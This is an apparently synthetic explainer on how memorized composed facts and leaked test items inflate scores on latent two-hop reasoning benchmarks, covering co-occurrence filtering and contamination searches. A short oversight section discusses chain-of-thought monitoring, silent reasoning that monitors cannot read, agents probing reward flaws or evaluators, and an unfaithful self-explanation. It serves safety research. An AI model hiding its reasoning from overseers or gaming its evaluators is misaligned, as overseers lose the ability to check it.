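# Memorized answers and leaked test items in latent two-hop question benchmarks

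## What a two-hop score is meant to show, and how memory can produce it

A latent two-hop question requires a language model to combine two facts and give the answer without writing out any steps. Researchers use these questions to find out how much a model can work out before it produces any text. But the model's training text may already contain the answer, in which case the model can repeat it without combining the facts.

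*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The question names the song *Imagine*, the head entity (e1), but not its performer, John Lennon, the bridge entity (e2). The answer entity (e3) is Yoko Ono. Two single-hop facts connect these entities: the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon (e1 to e2), and the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono (e2 to e3). Together they yield the composed fact that the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is Yoko Ono (e1 to e3). *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) writes each relation as a function, so that r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the two-hop question asks for r2(r1(e1)). The test is informative only if the model knows both single-hop facts and has to work out the composed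 one.

### Making the model answer at once

A model that can write before answering will often name the bridge first ("The performer of Imagine is John Lennon") and then look up Lennon's spouse, which splits the hard question into two easy ones. This written reasoning is called chain of thought, and a latent test has to prevent it, usually with an instruction. Balesni and colleagues told models to answer "with a single noun phrase, without any reasoning". In their fine-tuning experiments, they also checked that responses containing the right answer did not contain the bridge, so "John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono" would not pass. They left out models such as OpenAI's o-series because experimenters cannot always suppress the reasoning those models do before answering.

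Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested a model of that kind, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt wrote the opening of the model's reply, put 20 example questions with bare answers in the prompt, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. A small risk remained that the model sometimes reasoned but the intermediary service did not return the reasoning.

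Greenblatt also tried adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler carries no information about the problem but gives the model more computation before it answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60%. Both figures are "without chain of thought", so comparing published scores requires checking what the prompts allowed.

### From answers to a score

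A model can get a two-hop question wrong because it doesn't know the facts or because it knows them but fails to combine them. Two-hop accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures, so researchers also ask each single-hop question separately. In work published in 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and introduced the term "compositionality gap" for failures to combine known facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model answers both single-hop questions correctly but the two-hop question incorrectly, and reports that the gap persists in newer models.

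Latent composability counts the successes instead:

latent composability = (questions with both single-hop facts and the two-hop answer correct) ÷ (questions with both single-hop facts correct)

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 two-hop questions. For 400 of them, it answers both single-hop questions correctly, and for 80 of those 400 it also answers the two-hop question correctly. Its latent composability is 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. The other 320 questions make up the compositionality gap, which is 80% of the questions whose facts the model knows. Read literally, "proportion of examples" means dividing by all 1,000 questions, which gives a gap of 32%. The gap and latent composability add up to 100% only when the gap is also divided by 400.

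Suppose the model also answers 25 two-hop questions correctly but gets at least one of the single-hop questions behind each of them wrong. Latent composability excludes these cases, but they are worth checking by hand. Sometimes the model will have missed a single-hop question because of its wording. Otherwise, it probably remembered or guessed the two-hop answer, since it can hardly have combined two facts without knowing both.

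The denominator can also be wrong, because a model may answer a single-fact question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes a second check on the single facts, which removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the first. In the invented example, that would leave 224 to 340 of the 400 questions. Relying on the first check alone raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. This error makes models look worse at composing than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of memorized answers.

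*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with reasoning switched off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. The models answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions whose single facts they knew. The formula counts a correct answer however the model arrived at it, so these scores alone don't show that the models silently compose facts about half the time.

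### Four routes to a correct answer

The test is meant to detect whether a model combines the facts, and there is evidence that models do this at least some of the time. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) decoded the internal states of six models as they processed two-hop prompts. Just after a model read a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine", they could recover the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it went on to answer correctly. The bridge generally appeared in early layers and the answer in later ones, as expected if the model resolves the first hop and then uses it for the second.

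A model can also recall the composed fact itself, which is a memorized composition. If somebody has written that the singer of *Imagine* married Yoko Ono, the model may have stored a direct link from the song to Ono and can then answer without identifying Lennon. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls such direct associations "factual shortcuts". The model has to remember the two single-hop facts in any case, but remembering the conclusion spoils the test.

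Item leakage is a different kind of memory, in which the training data contains the benchmark question itself, usually with its answer. It can spoil even a question that joins two facts nobody had connected before, because the benchmark file connects them. The same ambiguity arises outside trivia. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes models that solved some problems from a school mathematics benchmark with no reasoning trace, and treats leaked solutions as a possible explanation alongside silent reasoning. Biran and colleagues released their questions publicly, which is normal and useful in research, but every such release makes leakage possible. Greenblatt removed some related question files from a public code repository for this reason and asked readers not to post them.

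Finally, the model may guess. Given only "The spouse of the performer is", without a song title, a model might still answer with a famous name, and sometimes that name will be the expected answer. Guessing works best when a question type has few possible answers or one dominant answer. Greenblatt designed question templates so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

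Yang and colleagues expect models to combine several pathways to reach an answer, from shallow matching of words that often occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found internal circuits for two-hop reasoning alongside shortcut circuits. So it may be impossible to label each correct answer as "reasoned" or "remembered", but a benchmark builder can still ask whether the model had the opportunity to memorize the answer.

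### How strong is the evidence from a corpus?

The direct way to look for that opportunity is to search the training text or, if the developer has not disclosed it, a proxy corpus of public text. The table lists what a search can find, from the strongest evidence of possible memorization to the weakest.

| What the search finds | In the *Imagine* example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The full test item with its answer | A file that pairs the question with "Yoko Ono" | The model could have learned this very answer |
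| A sentence that states the composed fact | "Yoko Ono married the singer of *Imagine*" | The model could have learned the conclusion, though not the test item |
| e1 and e3 in one document, with no such sentence | A long page about the 1970s that mentions the song and, elsewhere, Ono | The model could have learned an association between the two names |
| None of these | No document contains both names | Memorization is less likely, but still possible |

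Even the top row shows only that the model could have remembered the answer. Models do not retain everything in their training data, and a model trained on a test item may still answer it by combining the facts. This hardly matters for scoring, because a correct answer to a leaked item is no longer good evidence of composition.

The hardest result to interpret is when e1 and e3 merely appear in the same document. Two names can share a document by accident, so a filter that discards every such question will discard some fair ones. But a shared document can help a model answer even when no sentence in it states the composed fact. In experiments with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two facts that had appeared in the same training document, but not two learned from separate documents. A cautious benchmark builder will therefore drop questions whose e1 and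 e3 co-occur and accept a smaller test.

An empty search result does not rule out memorization, because the search may miss a nickname, a translation or a paraphrase, and a proxy corpus is not the model's actual training data. Balesni and colleagues consider filtering at the scale of a training corpus so difficult that they draw no strong conclusion about how much memorization contributes. Searching a database of facts is easier but covers less. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose end points are directly linked in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. This removes some easy shortcuts, but ordinary prose may still link the end points of the remaining chains.

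### Where the early question sets came from

Press and colleagues built Compositional Celebrities, a set of questions about the birthplaces of famous people. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 prompts from it, in 14 question types, with 117 countries as the unstated middle step. The odd pairings of facts were meant to guard against memorization. People seldom write down the telephone calling code of the country where a celebrity was born, so a model would presumably have to work it out. A later audit, described in the next section, used a corpus to test this assumption about what people write.

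Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, from Wikidata. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They describe no corpus search, and they used the set to test for two effects rather than to measure accuracy. The first was whether mentioning "Superstition" rather than another song made the model's internal state point more strongly to Stevie Wonder. The second was whether strengthening that signal brought the model's response closer to its response when the prompt named Wonder directly. Both effects appeared together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. This is evidence that a two-hop pathway exists, though the researchers said it might not be the pathway that determines the answer.

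Biran and colleagues' set, also built from Wikidata, has 82,020 questions, including the *Imagine* example. To guard against shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could still answer when the prompt left out e1 or the first relation, which were 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. They did not search any corpus for the composed facts. Balesni and colleagues later ran 19 models on questions from this set with the same filter, and still did not confidently attribute the correct answers to reasoning.

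Both Wikidata sets favor well-documented entities. This helps find facts that models know, but it also weakens the test, because the more people write about a song and its singer, the more likely someone is to have written down the composed fact too.

### Why this matters for oversight

Some researchers hope to supervise AI agents by reading their chain of thought, which works only to the extent that models need to write their reasoning down. Balesni and colleagues study two-hop questions for this reason. If a model cannot join even two facts silently, it may also have to write out the more complex reasoning behind serious harm. Memorized answers inflate the score, which makes hidden reasoning look more capable than it is. Real silent composition would be a concern because it lets a model fit more reasoning into the same amount of writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that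 joining two facts at each written step, instead of one, could in principle double the depth of reasoning. Memory can also mislead an overseer who relies on a model's explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored lookup patterns, then described the ordinary method of carrying digits. Balesni and colleagues themselves doubt that trivia questions represent the reasoning that worries overseers. An agent looking for flaws in its reward function, or working out how its evaluators test it, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues therefore suggest testing monitors directly on agents that attempt whole tasks. Detkov and colleagues report mixed results that give this doubt some support. The three models that answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory answered all of them correctly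 when the prompt stated the facts, but on random networks described in the prompt they could name a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. A low trivia score is therefore weak reassurance about an agent that has the facts in its prompt.

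## Searching a corpus for composed facts

Compositional Celebrities relies on a guess that people seldom write certain pairs of facts together. A co-occurrence check tests such a guess by searching a large collection of text for documents that contain both e1 and e3. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used this kind of check to build the SOCRATES benchmark, described in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* For each of its 7,232 two-hop questions, they found no document that contains both e1 and e3.

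One example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson is the starting entity (e1), the unstated bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may appear together so often in a model's training data that it can answer without identifying the year.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of relations whose end points people seldom write about together.
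2. Collect every known name for e1 and e3.
3. Search whole documents for any name of e1 together with any name of e3.
4. Drop the question if even one document matches.
5. Confirm that the text does contain e1 with e2, and e2 with e3.

### Choosing the relations

A good question needs a composed fact that is rarely written down and an answer that pages about e1 don't otherwise mention. Hardly anybody has written that the United States hosted the Olympics in the year of Johansson's birth, but the question is a poor candidate because nearly every biography of Johansson mentions the United States for some other reason. If the question asked for the winner of the 1984 Nobel Prize in Literature, Jaroslav Seifert, the search would match far fewer pages.

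Choosing relations this way makes the benchmark narrower and a little odd. It tends to exclude natural questions about spouses, hometowns and employers, because people write about those connections. Many of the remaining questions join two facts that have only a year in common.

A model can also guess the bridge from a name. For example, it can guess the city of the University of Warsaw without knowing any facts about the university. Yang and colleagues removed questions whose bridge a model could infer. Detkov and colleagues have a similar rule for ImplicitHop, under which no entity in a chain may appear in the name of an earlier one. Their check for direct links in Wikidata is a quick first pass before any text search. It would catch the Olympics question because Wikidata records Johansson's citizenship.

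### Collecting the names

Yang and colleagues started from about 100,000 candidate chains and took alternative names for the entities from Wikidata. They then searched with a tool that Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) describe in *What's In My Big Data?* The tool uses an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book: for each word, it stores a list of the documents that contain the word. To find documents with two names, the program compares the lists and doesn't have to reread the text. A query for one question has this form:

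(any name of e1) AND (any name of e3)

Searching for more of an entity's names can prevent misses but can also add false matches. Wikidata's names for the golfer Jack Nicklaus include "Bear" and "Karnak", so a page about grizzly bears or an Egyptian temple can count as a page about Nicklaus. The SOCRATES search also ignored capitalization, so a search for the song *Imagine* matches every document that uses the verb "imagine" and would flag a large share of pages about Yoko Ono.

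In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how much noise this adds. They labeled each name, description and pronoun in English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to. For 1,000 entities, they then compared searching by label with several ways of searching by name, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each retrieved passage concerned the entity. Searching by label stayed at least 97% precise however many passages they retrieved. Precision fell to 84% when they matched only the main name, with capitals, and to 27% when they matched all aliases and ignored capitals, which is close to the SOCRATES method. Adding aliases retrieved some genuine mentions, but the extra noise outweighed them.

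A precision of 27% would be too low for most purposes, but it is more tolerable in a filter. A false alarm throws away a usable question, while a miss leaves in a question whose answer the model may have memorized. Yang and colleagues started with 100,000 candidates, so they could lose many good questions. Someone who has only 300 handwritten questions should remove aliases that are ordinary words before searching, to avoid losing too many.

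### Documents or training sequences?

Developers cut and join documents into sequences of a fixed length, and the model learns from each sequence separately. Memorization therefore depends on whether e1 and e3 appeared in the same sequence. Outsiders seldom know where documents were cut, so Yang and colleagues searched whole documents instead.

Searching by document is the stricter choice when documents are long. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in two well-known public collections was an encyclopedia of about 28 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Splitting it into training sequences of 16,000 tokens would produce more than 1,700 of them. A document search would count two names at opposite ends of the book as a match, even though they would never appear together during training.

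Whole-document search isn't always stricter, though. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* that most training pipelines pack randomly chosen documents into one sequence and let the model draw on all the earlier text in it. A page about Johansson could land just before a page about Seifert, and a document search would miss the pair. Such chance pairings seldom repeat, so they probably teach a model very little. The paper's experiments are consistent with this. They compared models of 1.3 billion parameters that could look back only within the same document with models that could also look back at unrelated neighbors. Without the neighbors, average accuracy on two trivia benchmarks was 11.6% rather than 10.3% with short sequences, and 11.0% rather than 8.0% with longer ones. The neighboring text seems to have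 been mainly a distraction.

Some pipelines avoid the problem entirely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that packs several documents into a 16K-token sequence but lets each token attend only to its own document. The pipeline also cuts long documents at different points on each pass through the data, so two names that fall in separate pieces on one pass may fall in the same piece on the next. This is another reason to search whole documents rather than the pieces from any one pass.

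When a developer publishes a model's training data in order, researchers can search the exact sequences the model was trained on. Yang and colleagues did this for OLMo, an openly documented model, checking 110 cases, 13 of which the model had answered correctly. This is the best kind of search available, but it works only for models whose developers release all the training data.

### Why one match is enough to drop a question

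Nobody can read every matching document, so Yang and colleagues dropped a question as soon as one document matched.

There is good evidence that models learn to recall a fact from documents that mention both of its entities. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that contain both the main entity in an ordinary trivia question and its answer. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to more than 55%. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents and hardly changed on those that had few.

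Dropping a question over a single match is reasonable if the builder has questions to spare, even though the evidence above suggests that one match should seldom matter. Gottesman and colleagues followed a one-billion-parameter model through training and found that it learned some facts after seeing the two entities together only one to ten times. A match in a public collection may also mean that the model's real training data contains several more.

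How many questions it costs depends on how common the names are. Suppose that e1 appears in n1 documents, e3 appears in n3, and the collection has N documents. If the two names have nothing to do with each other, then

expected shared documents = n1 × n3 ÷ N

Suppose a hypothetical actor's name appears in 100,000 of 4.8 billion documents. If 50 million documents mention the answer, as might happen with a famous city, chance alone would produce about 1,040 documents that mention both. If only 20,000 documents mention the answer, the expected number is 0.4, and about a third of such questions will have at least one accidental match. Real counts are usually higher because names cluster by topic and long documents contain many names. A strict filter therefore favors questions with rare answers, so the remaining questions are not a fair sample of the original set.

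### Confirming the single-hop facts

The last step looks for matches, whereas the earlier steps checked that there were none. Yang and colleagues required e1 and e2 to appear together in Dolma v1.5, a public collection of about three trillion tokens made for training language models, and required the same of e2 and e3. A model can hardly be expected to know the two single-hop facts if nobody has written them down.

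This step also guards against a broken search. If the builder has misspelled e1 or listed a formal name that nobody uses, the search for e1 with e3 will find nothing and the question will look clean. The search for e1 with e2 will also find nothing, which exposes the mistake.

Noisy aliases cause the opposite error at this stage. In the search for composed facts, a page about grizzly bears that matches an alias for Jack Nicklaus leads the builder to discard a usable question. The same page can make an unconfirmed fact look confirmed when the builder is checking that Nicklaus appears together with his birth year. It therefore makes sense to use every alias in the first search and only distinctive names in the second. Even after a true match, the builder has to ask the model both single-hop questions.

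### The proxy corpus and the item counts

As their proxy corpus, Yang and colleagues used six public text collections, which together contain about 4.8 billion unique documents.

Two studies give some reason to trust a proxy corpus. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents matching trivia questions in five collections and found that the questions ranked in nearly the same order by count in each, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Wikipedia and a sample of Dolma for the end points of multi-hop questions.

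These correlations show that pairs common in one collection tend to be common in another, but a filter needs pairs with no matches in the proxy to have none in the real data. The trivia figures can't show this, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with zero matches as probable errors, and many of the questions they kept had between 100 and 100,000 matches. The proxy is therefore better for finding pairs that the model has probably read together than for proving that it has never read a pair together.

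The check removed about 68% of the roughly 100,000 candidates because at least one document contained both e1 and e3, leaving about 32,000. The researchers had chosen the relations to avoid such matches, which suggests that judgment alone is not enough to prevent them.

After the filter, Yang and colleagues kept only a sample of the year-type questions, presumably to stop them from dominating the benchmark. This sampling, rather than contamination, explains the last drop, to 7,232 questions. The total reduction of 93% therefore overstates how many candidates failed the co-occurrence check.

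### What the search found in Compositional Celebrities

Yang and colleagues also ran a co-occurrence check on Compositional Celebrities, using Dolma v1.5. They found at least one document containing both e1 and e3 for 7,415 of its 8,693 questions (85.3%), which leaves 1,278 clean questions. The paper's table misprints this total as 1,728, but its rows add up to 1,278. The researchers didn't search for every alias, so a fuller search would probably have flagged more questions.

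Odd pairings of facts turned out to be poor protection. But the 85.3% isn't the share of answers that a model has memorized, as a comparison of two question types makes clear. Both ask about a person's birth country, and each has 468 questions:

| What the question asks for | Questions with e1 and e3 in one document | Questions with no match |
|---|---|---|
| The country's capital | 468 (100%) | 0 |
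| The country's name in Urdu | 96 (20.5%) | 372 |

Biographies of an actor born in Lyon will mention Paris if the actor studied there, moved there or opened a film there. They don't need to include the fact that Paris is the capital of the country where the actor was born. Finding the actor's name and "Paris" on the same page therefore doesn't prove that anybody wrote the composed fact.

It doesn't show that the question tests two-hop reasoning either. A model that has often read the actor's name near "Paris" might produce "Paris" when a question mentions the actor and a capital. And if the actor was born in Paris, the model can answer from the birthplace alone, without working out the country. Dropping all 468 capital questions is the right decision because such shortcuts are possible, even though no one has shown that the model memorized the composed facts.

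Questions whose answers are rounded latitudes or longitudes also had a match in all 468 cases, but these matches provide almost no evidence of memory. The answer is a small whole number, which a long page about a celebrity is likely to contain as an age, a date or part of an address. A benchmark builder who wants to use numerical answers has to search for the number next to a word such as "latitude", or else accept that the check will reject nearly every question.

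The Urdu questions look much better, and they make up 372 of the 1,278 clean questions (29%). Their advantage is that if no document contains both the actor's name in English and the country's name in Urdu, a model trained on those documents can't have copied the pairing directly. It must at least have translated the country's name.

Much of the low match rate, however, probably comes from the language of the corpus. Dolma is mostly English, as are the ten collections that Elazar and colleagues studied. A multilingual model may have been trained on an Urdu article about the actor, with both names in Urdu script, and a search for the actor's English name won't find it. If a search finds no match, the composed fact wasn't in the searched text in the searched spelling.

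### What else a search can miss

Searches miss mentions because of translation, but also because writers refer to things without naming them. When Gottesman and colleagues searched by label for the city of Buffalo, New York, they found mentions such as "his hometown" and "a town on the banks of Lake Erie", which no list of names would catch. Searching whole documents limits this problem, because a person called "she" has usually been named earlier in the text. It misses a document only when the text never uses a listed name for one of the entities.

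A builder can search by label instead, but labeling is slow. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days to label 3.6 billion tokens on eight powerful graphics processors. At that speed, Dolma's three trillion tokens would take the same processors more than 11 years. Kandpal and colleagues used a simpler program that recognizes named entities but doesn't resolve pronouns, and processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on one large machine. A well-equipped team could do the same, and the labels would help with a name like "Bear".

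A search can also miss composed facts in tables. A table might list people with their birth country and that country's capital, stating hundreds of composed facts. The search finds none of them if whoever prepared the public collection removed tables, or if the table uses country codes instead of names. The model's developer may still have kept the full table.

Developers may also train on text that isn't in any public collection, such as archives they have bought, and they have newer web pages than a collection that is a few years old. Yang and colleagues also tried a filter based on Google Search, which can reach pages outside the six collections, but no outside search can reach private data.

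Yang and colleagues worry most about synthetic text, because developers could generate it from the same kind of database that supplies the questions. A program that goes through Wikidata and writes a sentence for every two-step chain would produce the composed facts that people don't bother to write. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Choosing stranger relations doesn't help, because the program would write even the odd sentences.

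### Reading a sample of the matches

Because a match can mean many things, a builder should read some of the matching documents before reporting what the filter removed. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, randomly selected 300 trivia questions and one matching document for each, then labeled the documents by hand. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. The questions were about ordinary single facts, which people do write down. The share of documents that state the answer should be much lower for composed facts.

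Two-hop questions call for slightly different labels:

- **States the composed fact.** The text connects e1 to e3 directly, as in "Yoko Ono married the singer of *Imagine*".
- **Connects them through the bridge.** The text gives both single-hop facts but not the conclusion. An encyclopedia's page for 1984 might list Johansson among the year's births and Seifert among its prizewinners.
- **Mentions both for unrelated reasons.** Nothing in the text joins the two.
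- **Isn't about one of them.** The match came from an alias or an ordinary word.

Documents with the second label are worth counting separately because Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that such documents may help a model answer the question even though they never state the answer. Documents with the last two labels are false positives.

Each question type should have its own sample. If capitals and Urdu names go into one pool, the capitals will supply most of the matches and hide the results for the Urdu names. Within each type, it's best to pick questions first and then one document for each, or a few celebrities with thousands of matches will fill the sample. If 33% of 300 sampled documents state the composed fact, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If a builder reads 60 random matches and none states the composed fact, the true share is probably below 5%.

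Reading a random sample of the matching documents is a good way to estimate how often the search raises false alarms, but a poor way to show that a particular question is clean. Suppose a question has 10,000 matching documents and 1% of them state the composed fact. A model trained on them has had 100 chances to learn it, but a person who reads 20 of them at random has only an 18% chance of finding even one that states it.

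A reader looking for a statement of the composed fact should start with the documents where the two names appear closest together, ideally in the same sentence, and also search for words that express the relation, such as "capital" or "married". One clear statement is enough to show that the corpus contains the composed fact. If a thorough reading finds none, a builder who is short of questions might keep the question in a separate group and report that group's score separately from the score on questions with no matches.

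## Searching for leaked test items

A co-occurrence check looks for text that might give away the composed fact, while a search for item leakage looks for the test question itself. If no document contains both e1 and e3, none can contain the question together with its answer, at least under the names the builder searched for. But builders normally run the co-occurrence check before they publish a benchmark, so it can't find copies of the benchmark that appear after publication. Anyone who tests a newer model has to search newer text for the questions.

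### How test items reach training data

Test items can leak most simply through the benchmark's own file. Researchers usually post their questions in a code repository or on a dataset-sharing site, where web crawlers and developers can find them. Leaking a two-hop file is especially harmful because it usually lists the bridge entity and the answer beside each question so that others can score the single hops.

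Many leaked items come from texts that quote or reuse a benchmark. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, traced leaked questions from popular benchmarks to the pages that contained them. One was a blog post that quoted a question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Another was a research paper that printed an example from OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions. Most of the leaked questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, came from a new dataset made by adding mistakes to GSM8K's solutions.

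Researchers reuse their favorite two-hop questions in their papers. The question about the performer of *Imagine*, for example, is in both Biran and colleagues' public set and Balesni and colleagues' paper. It has had more chances to enter a model's training data than the thousands of questions in the set that nobody has quoted. Benchmark builders should leave such quoted questions out of the score.

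Developers can also add test items by accident in the data for later stages of training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The reinforcement learning problems in that data included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team had tried to remove test items from its data, and has since fixed the error. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MIXTUREVITAE*, searched their own corpus of 346 million documents for overlap with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Three collections of instructions and math and science problems accounted for 90% of the overlapping documents.

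The synthetic text that Yang and colleagues worry about can also reproduce test items by accident. A developer who fills a template such as "The spouse of the performer of ___ is" with Wikidata entries will produce some of the same questions as a benchmark built that way.

### Matching runs of words or characters

The usual way to find leaked items is to look for n-gram overlap. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set the pattern that many later audits follow:

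1. Split the test item into every run of 13 consecutive words.
2. Search the training text for each run. If the item has fewer than 13 words, search for the whole item.
3. Set the item aside as possibly leaked if even one search finds a match.
4. Score the model again on the remaining "clean" items.

Counting a single n-gram match as a leak can flag almost every item in a benchmark. *GLaM* (2021) applied this method to a later Google model, with n varying between datasets, and found that only 8% of BoolQ items and 2% of DROP items were clean. Both benchmarks give the model a passage to read, which may be on the web without the question. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, point out that a match on a BoolQ passage can't reveal the yes-or-no answer.

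Other audits match characters instead of words. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), OpenAI counted a shared run of 50 characters as contamination when it tested GPT-4. Xu and colleagues also use 50 characters, but they measure how much of an item matches. Their program takes a 50-character substring starting at each word of the item and calculates

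η = (substrings that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all the item's substrings)

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more.

### Searching 46 terabytes

Xu and colleagues searched about 46 terabytes of text, far too much to reread for every substring, so they used an FM-index, a data structure common in genetics. An FM-index is based on a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list. The full list would take several times as much storage as the text, so an FM-index keeps only a sample of it and a compressed record of the character just before each sorted position.

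To count a phrase, the program starts with its last character and works backward. For "ana" in "banana", it first finds the three "a"s. Two of these have an "n" just before them, and both of those "n"s have an "a" just before them, so "ana" occurs twice. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase, not the amount of text.

The index takes up 44% as much storage as the text. Building it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Counting how often a 50-character string appears in DCLM-baseline, the largest of the collections at 17 terabytes, takes under two seconds. At that speed, searching for all 82,020 of Biran and colleagues' questions one after another would take about 40 hours.

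Xu and colleagues used the index to audit up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (text to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Next web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
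| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The SQuAD figures are among the least worrying, although they look the worst, because for reading tests the program searched for the passage rather than the question. For MMLU and ARC, it searched for the questions themselves. A language model sorted the dirty items from all the benchmarks. It found the question and its correct answer together, exactly as in the benchmark, for 83% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline and 58% in the January 2025 crawl.

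Leaks also change from one crawl to the next. The share of dirty SQuAD passages rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between consecutive crawls, so a clean result for one crawl is weak evidence about another. Searching only a sample of a corpus is even riskier. Kim and colleagues searched up to a million of DCLM's roughly 630 million documents and found matches for 0.64% of MMLU items and 0.08% of ARC-Challenge items. Xu and colleagues searched the full DCLM-baseline and found matches for 27.7% and 32.6%. The two audits used different matching rules, but most of the gap presumably comes from how much text they searched.

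Xu and colleagues' 24 benchmarks and the 12 that Kim and colleagues checked include no set of two-hop questions about named entities. Xu and colleagues also run an online bulletin whose core table covers the same 24 benchmarks. The bulletin accepts uploads of other benchmarks, so someone building a two-hop set could request an audit of it, though uploading an unpublished set risks leaking it.

No one seems to have published a search of a pretraining corpus for items from any latent two-hop benchmark, so the share of leaked questions in sets such as TwoHopFact is unknown. *BRIEF-Pro* (2025) reports five-word overlap for three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it compares their reading passages with the training examples for a text-compression tool, not with a pretraining corpus.

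### Why short questions slip through

"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" has nine words and 46 characters, so a program that searches only for matching runs of 13 words or 50 characters cannot check it. If the program then reports zero matches, the question appears not to have leaked, even though it was never checked.

Published methods differ in how they handle short items. GPT-3's developers searched for the whole item, as step 2 above describes. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the paper on Google's Med-PaLM 2, counts a match on either the entire question or 512 consecutive characters. Either rule would catch an exact copy of the *Imagine* question.

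*Latxa* (2024), which presents a language model for Basque, sets n according to the typical length of each benchmark's items and leaves out items shorter than n. This was sensible, since the median question in one of its tests has only four words, but it means that a two-hop question shorter than n is not checked for leakage.

Nguyen and colleagues' method is poorly suited to two-hop questions because they are too short. The program removes common words such as "the" and "of" before it forms 13-word runs, which leaves only "spouse performer imagine" from the example. It then flags a document only if at least three different runs match. A question would need at least 15 less common words to produce three runs by itself, and hardly any two-hop question has that many.

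Xu and colleagues' formula is undefined (0 ÷ 0) for questions shorter than 50 characters. But their audit flagged the 28-character question "Where do you buy vegetables?", so the program evidently searches for the whole question when it is short. The match was a line of dialogue unrelated to the benchmark. They report that very short questions cause such false positives, which make up 1–3% of dirty items.

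A leak is only a little easier to detect when the question is longer. One version of the Olympics question from SOCRATES reads, "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year when Scarlett Johansson was born?" It has 14 words, so it contains two 13-word runs, one without "Which" and one without "born". If a web page has the same question without the word "when", neither run matches. The 50-character measure matches only one of the question's six substrings, the one that starts with "Which", because the others extend into or past "when". η is therefore 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, and the leaked question counts as clean.

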